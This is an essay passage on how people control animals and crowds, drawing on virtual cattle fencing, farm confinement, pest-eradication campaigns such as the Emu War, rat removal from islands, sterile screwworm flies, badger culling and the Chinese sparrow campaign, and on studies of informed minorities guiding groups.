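A virtual fence keeps cattle in without posts or wire. The farmer draws a boundary on a map, and each animal wears a satellite-tracking collar. *Differential response of Angus-Hereford and Rarámuri Criollo cattle* describes how the collar works. It calculates the animal's position, speed and direction, and makes a warning sound as the animal nears the boundary. If the animal keeps going, the collar gives it a mild electric shock. After enough repetitions, most animals turn back at the sound.

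*Effects of virtual fencing on behavior, cortisol concentrations, feed intake* followed 32 dairy cows during training and for four weeks afterward. Some moved to a new plot weekly and others daily.

| Period | Warnings per cow per day (moved weekly / daily) | Shocks per cow per day (weekly / daily) | Share of warnings that worked without a shock (weekly / daily) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8.2 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 1.4 | 66% / 66% |
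| Week 1 | 10.0 / 11.6 | 0.84 / 0.80 | 90% / 90% |
| Week 2 | 9.8 / 16.3 | 0.56 / 1.1 | 92% / 90% |
| Week 3 | 9.4 / 16.5 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 95% / 99% |
| Week 4 | 6.4 / 14.1 | 0.18 / 0.18 | 93% / 98% |

By the fourth week, a cow was shocked only about once every five or six days. Cows that moved to a new area each day still approached the boundary often enough to set off 14 warning sounds a day, probably because they had to find each new boundary. They had learned what the sound meant, so it still worked in places they had never been.

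The cyborg beetles showed the opposite trend, responding less and less to repeated pulses. A cow can avoid the shock by turning at the sound, but a beetle could do nothing to avoid the next pulse. The collar also works without a theory of why a particular cow wants to leave. It measures where she is and reacts, which is the simplest form of feedback.

Cattle differ in how they learn to respond to a virtual fence. *Training Rarámuri Criollo Cattle to Virtual Fencing in a Chaparral Rangeland*, a trial on a Californian ranch, found that the more active cows typically encountered the fence more often at the start. The herd as a whole adapted, and the fence contained it at a high rate. *Effects of Social Facilitation and Introduction Methods for Cattle*, a study of Angus cattle on the Danish island of Fanø, treated the first 11 days as a learning period and then followed the animals for another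 26.

A virtual fence deters animals from crossing but can't physically stop them. A frightened or very hungry cow can walk through despite the shock, so a farmer whose field borders a busy road would still have good reason to build a physical fence.

### Biting, pecking and disease

Confined animals still do things their keepers want to prevent. Pigs in crowded pens sometimes bite one another's tails, which can cause serious wounds and infections. Many farmers respond by cutting off part of each piglet's tail. This leaves less tail to bite but doesn't remove the causes of biting, such as boredom or competition for food. The European Union bans farmers from doing this routinely, but the practice remains common there.

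Hens peck at one another's feathers and skin, sometimes fatally. Zootecnica International's *Housing systems in laying hen husbandry* quotes the European Food Safety Authority's view that this is a serious problem in many systems. It is especially hard to control in large-group cages and cage-free barns, though better housing, management and breeding can reduce it. Conventional cages stop hens from doing some of the things they are most strongly motivated to do. Farmers can therefore limit some unwanted behaviour by confining hens more tightly, but this harms the hens' welfare.

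Disease is harder still to control, and keeping many similar animals close together helps it spread. The number of pigs slaughtered worldwide dipped in 2019 and 2020, which Faunalytics thinks may be due to swine fever and the mass culls that followed it in Asia. Vietnam killed about 6% of its pigs, and by one estimate China's losses equaled 0.78% of its economic output. By 2022, pig slaughter was rising again. According to an FAO forecast published by 3tres3 (2025), bird flu outbreaks continued in major producing regions but had only a limited effect on chicken meat production.

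Honeybees are the least confined of the major farmed animals. A beekeeper provides the hive, but the bees fly freely and return because their colony is there. Auburn University (2026) surveyed more than 2,300 American beekeepers, who together kept 219,000 colonies.

| Survey year, from April to April | Share of colonies lost |
|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 55.1% |
| 2024–25 | 55.6% |
| 2025–26 | 39.9% |

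The president of a honey producers' association said that losing 15–20% of colonies would be acceptable. Commercial beekeepers with more than 500 colonies lost a smaller share than hobbyists with fewer than 50, so expertise or equipment may help, but the problem affected operations of every size.

Despite these losses, the number of colonies in the United States rose by 6.3% during 2025, to 2.81 million, according to official figures reported in goodka's *Honey Bee Industry Update*. Beekeepers replace lost colonies by dividing strong ones and buying new queens. A beekeeper who starts with 100 colonies and loses 40 must create two new colonies for every three survivors to get back to 100. This takes work and money, and it maintains the number of colonies without making any one colony much safer.

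Pig and poultry farmers also restock after an outbreak. Keepers can therefore firmly control the size of a population while having much less control over what happens to its members. That is usually enough for someone who wants honey or pork, but it would be a poor result for a controller who cared about each individual.

### Why people domesticated so few large mammals

Human intelligence has not been enough to domesticate most large mammals. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond counts 148 species of large wild land mammals that eat mainly plants or a mixed diet, of which people domesticated only 14. Diamond argues that a species can be domesticated only if it meets every one of several conditions. It must eat food that people can easily supply, grow quickly, breed in captivity, be reasonably good-tempered, not panic too easily, and live in groups with a hierarchy in which a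 human can take the top place. By his account, cheetahs failed because they rarely bred in captivity, elephants because they grow too slowly, and zebras because they are vicious.

Modern breeders, even with the advantages of science, have had little success in domesticating animals such as the eland, the moose and the zebra. This is Diamond's best evidence against the alternative explanation that people had no need of more species or had not yet tried to domesticate them. However, it is easy to find a flaw in a species after an attempt to domesticate it has failed. Comparing zebras with modern horses is also somewhat unfair, because horses have been bred for thousands of years and nobody can test the temper of their wild ancestors.

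The fox experiment suggests that some of the tests matter more than others. Foxes don't live in herds, and most of Belyaev's were frightened or aggressive, yet selection changed their temperament within a few generations. This worked because they bred in captivity and matured within about a year. Slow growth and a refusal to breed are more basic obstacles because they slow or prevent selection itself. Breeding six generations of elephants, for example, would take most of a century.

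People can also farm animals without domesticating them. Javanaud and Poore give the example of farms that extract bile from bears, often after catching them in the wild. Until a ban in 2020, commercial farms in China raised bamboo rats, civets and porcupines for food. Chinese law still recognises 33 kinds of livestock and poultry, including the emu. The Australian soldiers who failed to defeat emus with machine guns had to find and hit birds that could run in any direction across open country, whereas a farmer can raise emus from chicks behind a fence.

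### Less than a second per hen

Keepers depend little on predicting individual animals, as the amount of labour on farms shows. One expert told Feed Strategy that a cage-free flock of 50,000 hens needs 1.6 people working about eight hours a day, or about 0.9 seconds per hen per day. Other estimates range from 32,000 hens per worker to 60,000 after the first few weeks, though the highest comes from a sales manager in the trade. Cows get more attention. According to University of Wisconsin-Madison Extension's *Labor savings from adopting automated milking systems*, American farms with milking robots spent about 4 to 12 minutes per cow per day on all the work of the milking herd, including feeding and breeding.

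Pig farming has moved in the same direction. 3tres3's *Trends in the U.S. hog industry's structure* (2026) reports that from 1982 to 2022, the number of pigs in the United States rose by 37% while the number of farms with pigs fell by 82%. The average farm therefore had more than seven times as many pigs in 2022 as in 1982. USDA Economic Research Service's *Productivity growth slows for specialized hog finishing operations* reports that on farms that fatten young pigs bought from elsewhere, labour efficiency improved by 83% between 1992 and 2004, but by only 3% over the next five years. The labour savings may therefore have limits.

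A farmer with 50,000 hens has less than a second a day for each one, which is too little to study its intentions. Most of the farmer's decisions concern the building, the feed and the breed, and each one affects the whole flock at once. Changing the feed recipe for 50,000 hens takes no more thought than changing it for five. This is why control of livestock scales up so well, while the work of fitting and steering cyborg insects grows with each insect.

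Individual attention matters most where the design of the barn fails. One expert quoted in WATTAgNet's *Calculating additional cage free production costs* said that the best workers in cage-free barns can anticipate welfare problems and respond to them. Another said that a new flock needs extra labour at first, but good habits formed early save work later. Like shepherds, these workers also rely on the intelligence of others, in this case the engineers, feed chemists and breeders who solved most of the problem of controlling the hens before they arrived.

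## What pest control and culling campaigns achieved

Farmers control livestock mainly with fences and feed, but people can rely on these much less with wild animals. Pest control campaigns therefore usually try to remove animals rather than direct their behavior. Some have cleared a species from an island or most of a continent. Others killed huge numbers of animals but left the population about the same size, and a few made the original problem worse.

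### The Emu War of 1932

The Australian force in the Emu War consisted of three soldiers: Major G. P. W. Meredith of the Royal Australian Artillery, a sergeant and a gunner. They had two Lewis machine guns and 10,000 rounds. In the popular version, which Cegłowski used as an argument against Bostrom, the Australian army went to war with a flock of birds and lost. About 20,000 emus had moved into the wheat farms around Campion in Western Australia, where they ate and trampled the crop and left gaps in the fences that rabbits could get through. The farmers, many of them veterans of the First World War, asked the defence minister for machine guns. He agreed on condition that soldiers fired them and the farmers paid for the ammunition.

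On 2 November, settlers tried to herd about 50 emus into an ambush, but the birds split into small groups and ran. Two days later the gunners waited beside a dam until more than 1,000 emus had come close. The gun jammed after 12 kills and the rest scattered. Meredith also mounted a gun on a truck, which could not catch the birds and bounced so much that the gunner never fired. By 8 November the soldiers had used 2,500 rounds, and estimates of the number of emus killed ranged from 50 to 500. The minister withdrew the soldiers after the press mocked the campaign, then sent them back when the farmers appealed. By early December they were killing about 100 birds a week.

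In his final report, Meredith claimed 986 confirmed kills for 9,860 rounds, exactly 10 rounds per bird, and added that 2,500 wounded emus had died later. The exact ratio is a reason to doubt the figures, and the total also looks high. Four weeks at 100 birds a week would make 400 kills, and adding even the settlers' highest figure for the first week gives only 900. If 986 is right, the soldiers killed about 5% of the emus.

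The cull made little difference to the number of emus, as the popular version says, but that version exaggerates the size of the force and leaves out what people in the district thought of the cull. A local newspaper judged in 1935 that the guns had saved what remained of the wheat, and farmers asked for soldiers again in 1934, 1943 and 1948. The government refused each time and relied on a bounty it had paid since 1923. Hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934, about 58 times Meredith's count. Farmers also put up barrier fences from the 1930s onwards.

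The bounty hunters had no better weapons than the soldiers, but there were far more of them, and they were spread over the same country as the birds. The soldiers' two machine guns worked best against a dense crowd, but emus scatter when threatened, unlike sheep, which bunch together. The fences dealt with the farmers' complaint because wheat growers only needed to keep emus out of the wheat.

### Clearing islands

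Conservationists have eradicated animals from hundreds of islands, mostly to protect native birds from rats, cats and goats that people had brought there. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,550 attempts on 998 islands between 1872 and 2019, 97% of them targeting mammals. Of the 1,227 completed attempts in which the animals did not later return from elsewhere, 88% succeeded.

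| Target | Attempts | Success rate | Median size of the cleared islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 820 | 88% | 10 hectares |
| Goats, deer and other hoofed animals, except pigs | 185 | 92% | 510 hectares |
| Cats | 117 | 87% | 260 hectares |
| Mice | 91 | 73% | 60 hectares |
| Rabbits and hares | 89 | 91% | 90 hectares |
| Stoats, weasels, mink and mongooses | 66 | 96% | 80 hectares |
| Pigs | 30 | 92% | 1,070 hectares |

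The typical island cleared of rats is small enough to walk around in under half an hour. The number of attempts per year peaked in the mid-2000s, but the area treated each year kept rising as conservationists moved to larger islands. Attempts on inhabited islands succeeded 82% of the time.

The headline figure makes the method look a little better than it is, because it leaves out 167 attempts after which the animals reinvaded, 135 of them involving rats. Counting those as failures to keep the island clear lowers the overall success rate to 78% and the rate for rats to 72%. Spatz and colleagues also note that people tend not to report failures. Even so, the record is impressive, given that success requires killing every target animal.

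Nearly all successful rat eradications used poison, often dropped from helicopters. According to *The LAST Mile* (Birand, Hay and colleagues, 2026), the usual reasons for failure are that some animals avoid the bait, invertebrates interfere with it, or it does not cover the whole island. *Climate oscillation and the invasion of alien species influence the oceanic distribution* reports that failure is more likely in the tropics and on islands with land crabs and coconut palms, and that the poison can harm people, pets, livestock and other wildlife.

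A well-documented attempt to eradicate rats failed on Henderson Island, which covers 43 square kilometres in the South Pacific. In August 2011, helicopters dropped 75 tonnes of poisoned bait on the island in an operation that cost about £1.5 million. Staff on the island saw no rats for three months, but a visitor saw one in March 2012, and the population then climbed back to between 50,000 and 100,000.

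Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!*, worked out from DNA how many rats had survived. The calculation relies on chance. When only a few animals breed, the frequency of each gene variant drifts, because a small sample of parents rarely carries the variants in exactly the old proportions. For a variant with frequency *p* and *N*ₑ breeding animals, the typical change in one generation is

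√[*p*(1 − *p*) / 2*N*ₑ]

In one generation, chance typically shifts the frequency of a gene variant at 30% by 4.6 percentage points with 50 breeders, but by only 1.4 with 500. The researchers compared 18 stretches of DNA in rats caught before and after the poisoning, and the changes fitted a breeding population of about 50, or some 60 to 80 rats in all. The operation had therefore killed more than 99.8% of the rats. Comparisons with rats from other islands ruled out a new arrival by boat.

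This is an extreme case of a population breeding back. If numbers triple in each generation, as the researchers assumed in their simulations, 70 rats become 51,000 in six generations. Independent reviews found no flaw in the way the team carried out the operation. Dense vegetation and the cost of keeping a ship and helicopters at the island had made it impractical to search for survivors, so nobody found out in time that a second drop might be needed.

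Conservationists can also create an "island" on land with a fence. *A review of predator exclusion fencing to create mainland islands in Hawaiʻi* covers 11 fenced sites with completed eradications. All 11 are free of cats. At nine of them, the cats left on their own. The hood on top of the fence faces outwards, so a cat can climb out but not back in. Rats took much more work to remove, and managers cleared them from eight of the 11 sites.

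### Sterile flies against the screwworm

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs on warm-blooded animals, usually in wounds, and its larvae eat the living flesh. American scientists cleared it from an area far larger than any of these islands by releasing sterile flies. Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), realised that this could work because the female mates only once, so she leaves no offspring if her mate is sterile.

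Suppose an area has *N* wild females and as many wild males, and that the population would otherwise multiply by *R* in each generation. If *S* sterile males compete equally for mates, only a fraction *N*/(*N* + *S*) of the females mate with a fertile male, so the next generation contains

*N*′ = *RN* × *N*/(*N* + *S*)

females. The table shows what follows for a million females and a fivefold growth rate.

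| Generation | Wild females if 9 million sterile males are released each time | Wild females if 3 million are released each time |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
| 3 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 4 | 50 | 9,390,000 |
| 5 | 0 | Still growing |

The wild population shrinks only if *S* is greater than (*R* − 1)*N*, which here means more than four million sterile males. Above that number, the method gets more effective over time, because the same release outnumbers the remaining wild males by a growing margin. Below it, the wild population grows and the same release becomes less effective. Hunting and trapping get harder as a population shrinks because the last few animals are the hardest to find, whereas sterile males search for the remaining females themselves.

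Knipling's colleagues tested the idea on the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954 and then in Florida. Workers bred flies by the million, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aircraft. Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, recounts that the United States considered the screwworm eradicated in 1966 and then worked with its neighbours to push the fly south through Mexico and Central America. The containment line ended up in the Darién Gap, the rainforest between Panama and Colombia. Progress was uneven, and confirmed cases in the United States rose from 473 in 1971 to nearly 100,000 the following year, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*.

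In 2023 the fly spread past the line. By October 2026, Mexico and the countries of Central America had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people. The first US case of the outbreak came on 3 June 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed animal cases in the United States |
|---|---|
| End of August | 48 |
| 29 October | About 75 |
| 6 November | 116 |
| 12 November | 128 |

The United States had only four new screwworm cases in August, and Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, said the administration had moved "at warp speed" to produce sterile flies. David Taylor, a retired USDA entomologist, had warned in July that the numbers would probably not stay low. By 12 November the total had reached 128, and the fly was in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona (Kite, 2026, *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations*). It was still spreading at the end of the month,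 and a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the response (Davies, 2026, *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*). *More New World screwworm cases are detected* (Scott, 2026) describes restrictions on moving livestock in all three states.

Sterile flies are scarce because the plants that bred them closed long ago, which Taylor attributed to overconfidence after the programme's success. In the 1960s and 1970s the United States released 500 million a week. When the new outbreak approached, Rollins told the president that the country needed 400 to 500 million a week, while the only plant in the hemisphere produced 100 million. A second plant opened in southern Mexico in June, and by September the government had released its billionth fly over Texas, a total it would have reached in two weeks at the old rate.

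### Gene drives against mosquitoes

Sterile males must be released repeatedly because they leave no descendants. A gene drive is a genetic modification that spreads by itself, because a carrier passes it to nearly all its offspring instead of the usual half. If a drive copies itself perfectly, does the insects no harm and starts as 1% of the gene copies in a population, the share of copies without it is squared each generation. After eight generations that share is 0.99²⁵⁶, or 7.6%, and the drive makes up about 92%. An ordinary gene with no effect on survival would still be at about 1%.

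A gene drive can spread a trait that blocks the malaria parasite, or one that makes the mosquitoes die out. In 2018, Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues at Imperial College London introduced a female-sterilising drive into two caged populations of *Anopheles gambiae*, a major carrier of malaria in Africa. Both populations collapsed within 11 generations.

Nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa by August 2026, according to Think Global Health's *As malaria spreads Africa needs data on gene edited mosquitos*. The closest work so far was done in Tanzania. *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* (2026) describes a local strain that inhibits malaria parasites taken from infected children. Its gene drive works only if a second strain supplies the enzyme that cuts the DNA. The work took place in a contained laboratory, and field trials need more research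 first, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*. Imperial's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* describes the team's plan, under which trials could begin in early 2027 using mosquitoes with the antimalarial trait but without the drive.

Human decisions have slowed these projects more than mosquito biology has. In Burkina Faso, the research consortium Target Malaria obtained biosafety, environmental and community approval for a small release of modified males that carried no gene drive, but the national authorities suspended its activities in August 2025, shortly after the release. The consortium has no releases planned in Uganda. Think Global Health gives good reasons for caution: modified mosquitoes could cross into countries that never agreed to them, and several other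 mosquito species also carry malaria in Africa.

Genetic control of rats and mice is further off. Birand and colleagues report that gene drives have so far worked inefficiently or not at all in mammals, and that in one model even a fast-spreading drive could take a decade or more to clear an island of 200,000 mice. They propose poisoning first and then releasing modified males that do not carry a gene drive. In their simulations of an island with 11,000 mice, the best version of this approach eradicated the mice in under 2.3 years, but only with intensive releases and monitoring. It relies on males whose offspring kill the mother before birth, and nobody has yet engineered such a mouse.

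### The badger trial

Killing some members of a group can change how the rest behave. The clearest evidence comes from England, where badgers carry bovine tuberculosis and can pass it to cattle. From 1998 to 2005 the government ran the Randomised Badger Culling Trial to find out whether killing badgers reduced the disease in herds. An independent scientific group designed the trial around 30 areas of about 100 square kilometres each, arranged in 10 sets of three. Within each set, chance decided which area got which treatment:

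- Proactive culling, in which teams trapped and shot badgers across the whole area, usually once a year.
- Reactive culling, in which teams killed badgers only on and near farms where cattle had caught tuberculosis.
- No culling.

The teams killed about 11,000 badgers. Ministers stopped the reactive culling in November 2003, when interim results showed about 27% more infected herds in the reactive areas than in the areas without culling. The proactive areas had 23% fewer newly infected herds than the comparison areas (95% confidence interval 12% to 33%), but land up to 2 kilometres outside the proactive areas had about 25% more. The second estimate is less certain, with an interval from a negligible fall to a 56% rise.

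The scientists attributed the rise to changes in the badgers' movements. Badgers live in groups that defend territories, so an infected animal normally meets few outsiders. Culling removes some residents, and the survivors roam more widely and mix with other groups. Researchers confirmed the roaming by feeding badgers bait containing coloured plastic beads and looking for the beads in droppings. Badgers ranged further in the culled areas and on land next to them. Infection became more common among the remaining badgers with each cull.

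How much this matters depends on the size of the culled area. A circular area of 100 square kilometres has a 2-kilometre ring around it that covers another 83. If cattle herds are spread evenly, a 23% fall inside and a 25% rise in the ring nearly cancel, leaving a net fall of about 1.2%. For an area of 1,000 square kilometres, the ring covers only 237, and the same percentages give a net fall of about 14%. The edge of an area grows more slowly than the area itself, which also helps herders. The scientific group concluded in 2007 that culling could make no meaningful contribution to controlling the disease in Britain. Later monitoring was more favourable, because the benefit inside the areas lasted for several years after culling ended while the rise outside faded. The government licensed new culls over larger areas from 2013, and these have killed more than 200,000 badgers.

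Statisticians now disagree about whether the trial found any effect. In 2024, Paul Torgerson and colleagues argued that the original analysis had used an unsuitable model. It included the number of herds as one explanatory variable among others, but they thought it should have compared the rate of infection per herd over time. In most of the models they built that way, the effect of culling disappeared. Cathal Mills, Rosie Woodroffe and Christl Donnelly, the last two of whom had worked on the trial, then reanalysed the data with a range of methods and again found that infection fell inside the culled areas and rose outside them. Torgerson's team has not accepted this. With only 10 pairs of areas to compare, the choice of model makes a large difference, so the percentages are less reliable than one might expect from a randomised trial of this size and cost. The evidence that culling makes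 badgers roam does not depend on those models.

### How survivors become harder to kill

The Henderson rats recovered by breeding, without becoming any harder to poison. When researchers fed captured survivors measured doses, every rat given at least 0.2 milligrams of poison per kilogram of body weight died. Repeated campaigns, however, can make the targets harder to kill, through learning or evolution. *Rattus population genomics across the Haida Gwaii archipelago* concludes that long-term poisoning meant only to reduce rat numbers is ineffective, because rats breed faster when there are fewer of them and because they evolve resistance or become wary of new food.

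Bait shyness is a learned defence. Rats try small amounts of an unfamiliar food and avoid it afterwards if they fall ill. John Garcia and colleagues measured this in 1955 by giving rats sweetened water while exposing them to gamma radiation, which made them sick. When later given a choice between sweet and plain water, unexposed rats took about 80% of their drink from the sweet bottle, compared with about 40% for rats given a mild dose and about 10% for those given a stronger one. A rat that survives a fast-acting poison learns to avoid the bait in the same way. Anticoagulants, including the poison used on Henderson, prevent this because they take days to make a rat ill, so it does not connect the illness with the bait.

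Rats then evolved resistance to anticoagulants. Warfarin came into wide use as a rat poison in the 1950s, and by 1960 some rats on farms on the Welsh border were surviving it. The resistance comes mainly from changes in a single gene, and it has a drawback, because resistant rats need more vitamin K. In 1977, J. H. Greaves and colleagues estimated how well rats with different copies of the gene survived and bred on Welsh farms where people used warfarin.

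| Copies of the resistance gene | Relative success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.68 |
| One | 1.00 |
| Two | 0.37 |

Rats with one copy of the resistant version of the gene do best, so neither version disappears. The resistant version settles at a frequency of 0.32/(0.32 + 0.63), or about 34%, where 0.32 is the disadvantage of having no copies and 0.63 is the disadvantage of having two. At that frequency, about 56% of young rats carry at least one copy. Farmers who kept using warfarin therefore maintained a population in which more than half the rats could resist it. Chemists developed stronger anticoagulants, but some rats have since evolved resistance to several of those.

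Australia's rabbits and the disease people used against them evolved together. The rabbits descend largely from a few that a landowner released for hunting in 1859, and within a decade or so people could kill two million a year without noticeable effect. In 1887 the government of New South Wales offered £25,000 for a new and effective way to exterminate them. None of the 1,456 suggestions it received proved both safe and effective.

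In 1950, scientists released the myxoma virus, which mosquitoes carry from rabbit to rabbit. It cut the rabbit population from an estimated 600 million to about 100 million. The original strain killed more than 99% of infected rabbits, but within a few years strains that killed 70–95% made up most of the virus in the wild. A rabbit that dies quickly gives mosquitoes little time to pick up the virus, so somewhat milder strains spread further. Very mild strains also spread less, because rabbits recovered from them too soon.

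The rabbits became more resistant at the same time. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young rabbits after successive epidemics and infected them all with the same strain of the virus. This strain killed about 90% of rabbits from a population never exposed to the disease, but only about a quarter of those caught after seven years of epidemics. By 1991 Australia had 200 to 300 million rabbits again. Some strains later became more lethal, apparently in response to the rabbits' resistance.

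Myxomatosis still controlled rabbits better than shooting, poisoning or fencing had, and for decades it kept their numbers well below the old level. But the scientists could not control how the virus evolved once they had released it. In 1995, while they were testing a second rabbit virus on an island off South Australia, it escaped from quarantine, and by the winter of 1996 it had established itself in four other states and territories.

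### China's campaign against sparrows

A campaign can also succeed at killing its targets and still be a disaster. In 1958 the Chinese government called on the whole population to destroy four pests: rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Sparrows were included because they eat grain. People tore down nests and banged pots and drums to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. The campaign nearly eliminated sparrows in much of the country, but sparrows also eat insects that damage crops, as Chinese zoologists had warned. In 1960 the government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list.

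By then China was in the worst famine in recorded history. Historians had long suspected that the loss of the sparrows contributed to it, and in 2025 the economist Eyal Frank and colleagues published an estimate of its effect. Few people had counted sparrows, so the researchers used climate and landscape to estimate each county's suitability for them. They compared harvests in more and less suitable counties before and after the campaign. Rice harvests fell about 5% further, and wheat harvests about 9% further, for each standard deviation of extra suitability. The state kept taking grain from the counties with the worst losses, which worsened hunger there. The researchers attribute nearly two million deaths to the killing of the sparrows.

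That number depends on the assumption that counties with good sparrow habitat would otherwise have fared like the rest. The government was also forcing farmers into communes and imposing harmful farming methods at the time, and if those policies did more harm in those counties, the estimate is too high. The comparison of harvests before 1958 makes this less likely but cannot rule it out. Even a much lower figure would outweigh any plausible benefit from saving the grain that sparrows ate.

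### Conditions for success

Four conditions explain most of the difference between these results: a closed border, a way to reach every animal, removal that outpaces breeding, and lasting funding. Without a closed border, killing can increase the number of animals. When Billie Lazenby and colleagues trapped feral cats at two open sites in Tasmania, the minimum number of cats known to be alive rose by 75% at one and 211% at the other, probably because newcomers moved in after the dominant residents had gone. Short borders are easier to close than long ones. Western Australia's rabbit fence, built between 1901 and 1907, ran for hundreds of kilometres and failed, but landowners who fenced single properties with wire netting got rid of their rabbits.

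Eradication has to reach every individual, so even a small shortfall can make it fail. On Henderson Island, killing 99.8% of the rats was not enough. Releasing sterile males or insects that carry gene drives has an advantage because the insects look for mates in places no trapper could search.

How fast people must kill a pest depends on how fast it breeds. A population that multiplies by *R* each year when left alone shrinks only if people remove more than 1 − 1/*R* of it each year. If it triples, they have to kill more than two-thirds every year, and killing half only slows its growth. A campaign can therefore kill two million rabbits a year while the population keeps growing.

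Eradication campaigns need funding even when so few animals are left that further spending looks wasteful. Bounties are poorly suited to this stage because a hunter who kills the last animal ends his own income. Britain avoided that problem in its campaign to eradicate the coypu, a large South American rodent that had escaped from fur farms and was damaging riverbanks in eastern England. From 1981, the campaign employed 24 trappers and promised them a bonus of up to three years' pay if they finished within 10 years. They caught the last known animals in 1989. The whole population lived in one region and no other coypus could arrive from outside, even though the marshes were not surrounded by sea.

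Intelligence helped mostly by making these conditions easier to meet. People can trap coypu without any theory, but nobody would have thought of releasing sterile flies to control wild ones without knowing how often the females mate. Even so, Knipling's method fails with only a fifth of the flies it needs, however well scientists understand it. In late 2026 the United States was still trying to rebuild the production capacity it had given up.

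## Steering moving crowds of people

People who manage a pilgrimage or a football ground usually want the same thing as the crowd, which is an advantage pest controllers don't have. A walking crowd also behaves somewhat like a flock, since people stay close to their companions and tend to go where others are going. Biologists have used this similarity to study how few members of a group need to know the way.

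### How a few members guide the rest

In the cockroach experiments, four robots acted as an informed minority by resting under one shelter. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, modelled the same kind of influence in groups that travel. Each simulated animal turns away from any neighbour that comes too close. If none is too close, it moves towards the neighbours within a wider range and lines up with them. Most members have no preferred direction. The informed ones do, and they choose their heading by combining the two influences:

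**d**′ = (**d** + *ω***g**) / |**d** + *ω***g**|

Here **d** is an arrow one unit long in the direction the neighbours suggest, **g** is an arrow of the same length in the animal's own preferred direction, and *ω* is the weight the animal gives to that preference. If the neighbours draw an informed animal east and its goal is due north, it heads about 27 degrees north of east when *ω* is 0.5, and north-east when *ω* is 1. No member signals to the others or knows which of them are informed.

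The researchers found that larger groups needed a smaller share of informed members to travel with the same accuracy. A rough calculation suggests why. If 100 members set off in random directions, their headings mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net pull equal to about 10 members, or 10% of the group. For 10,000 members, the net pull is about 100 members, or 1%. Informed members all pull in the same direction, so a smaller share of them can outweigh the random pull in a larger group. Honeybees fit this pattern, since about 5% of a swarm can guide the rest to a new nest.

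Informed members who insist on their own direction may lose their followers. In groups of 50 with five informed members, a higher *ω* made the group more accurate but also more likely to split. The robot fish that always swam clockwise similarly disrupted the shoal it was supposed to lead.

Couzin and his co-authors also gave informed members conflicting goals. In a group of 100, five members preferred one direction and five preferred another. The group travelled between the two directions when they were close, and chose one at random when they were far apart. In the latter case, adding a sixth member to one side was enough to make the group choose that side, although no member could count how many preferred each direction.

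### Silent groups in a hall

Dyer, Ioannou and colleagues (2008), in *Consensus decision making in human crowds*, tested these predictions on 40 groups of eight people, mostly students and schoolchildren. Each group started in the middle of a circle 10 metres across, with the numbers 1 to 16 around its edge. The researchers told everyone to keep walking, stay together and not talk or gesture. They also gave each person a slip of paper. Most slips said only to stay with the group, but some said to go to a particular number without leaving the group.

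Twenty of the groups did the test with zero, one and two informed members. Having one informed person in a group of eight brought the group significantly closer to the target number. Adding a second made no significant difference to accuracy, which was already very high. Groups also reached the edge faster with two informed people than with none.

In the other 20 groups, the researchers gave some people one target and others the number directly opposite. Eight of these groups took part in only some of the tests.

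| Informed people on each side | Groups tested | Followed the larger side | Followed the smaller side | Followed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2 | 20 | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| 4 against 2 | 12 | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| 3 against 1 | 12 | 75% | 8% | 17% |

A majority of one therefore usually won, as the model had predicted. When two people wanted to go each way, the pair that started closer together tended to win. Disagreement did not slow the groups down significantly, perhaps because one side gained an early lead and the rest followed.

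The instructions made agreement easier. Three groups split up during the conflict tests, and each time the researchers reminded them to stay together and started again. The uninformed people also had no other destination. The test did not fully rule out signals, because informed people often glanced over their shoulders at the group or faced it while walking backwards towards the target.

Dyer and colleagues later tested a group of 200 people. The results appear in Wu and Sun (2014), *Computer Simulation of Leadership, Consensus Decision Making and Collective Behaviour in Humans*.

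| Informed people | Share of the 200 | Share of the group that arrived | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 5% | 222 seconds |
| 10 | 5% | 89% | 250 seconds |
| 20 | 10% | 100% | 75 seconds |

The drop between 10 informed people and five suggests that influence fades quickly below some minimum, but the researchers called this evidence anecdotal because they tested only one group of that size. Wu and Sun then simulated the experiments, with 100 runs for each combination of walking speed and share of informed people. The large simulated groups also became highly accurate once more than about 10% of their members were informed. But simulated groups of ten did best with both informed people in the centre, while the real groups did best with one in the centre and one at the edge. The simulated leaders knew from the start where their target was, whereas a real person in the middle of a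 group has to look for the target and push through the others.

In *Leadership in Moving Human Groups*, Boos, Pritz and colleagues (2014) paid people to reach goals in a computer game instead of telling them to cooperate. Each player could see only the movements of players nearby, but an informed minority could still lead the majority.

Strangers in a street follow one another much less. Discover describes an experiment in which up to 15 actors stopped and stared at a camera on a building for a minute. More passers-by looked up when there were more actors, but on average only 27% did. Looking up takes almost no effort, so actors would probably persuade even fewer passers-by to change their route.

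### When a crowd moves as one mass

Leading by example works only if people can see the leader and choose their own steps, and in a very dense crowd they can do neither. A steward may signal to the people in front to stop, but those behind cannot see the signal and keep pressing forward.

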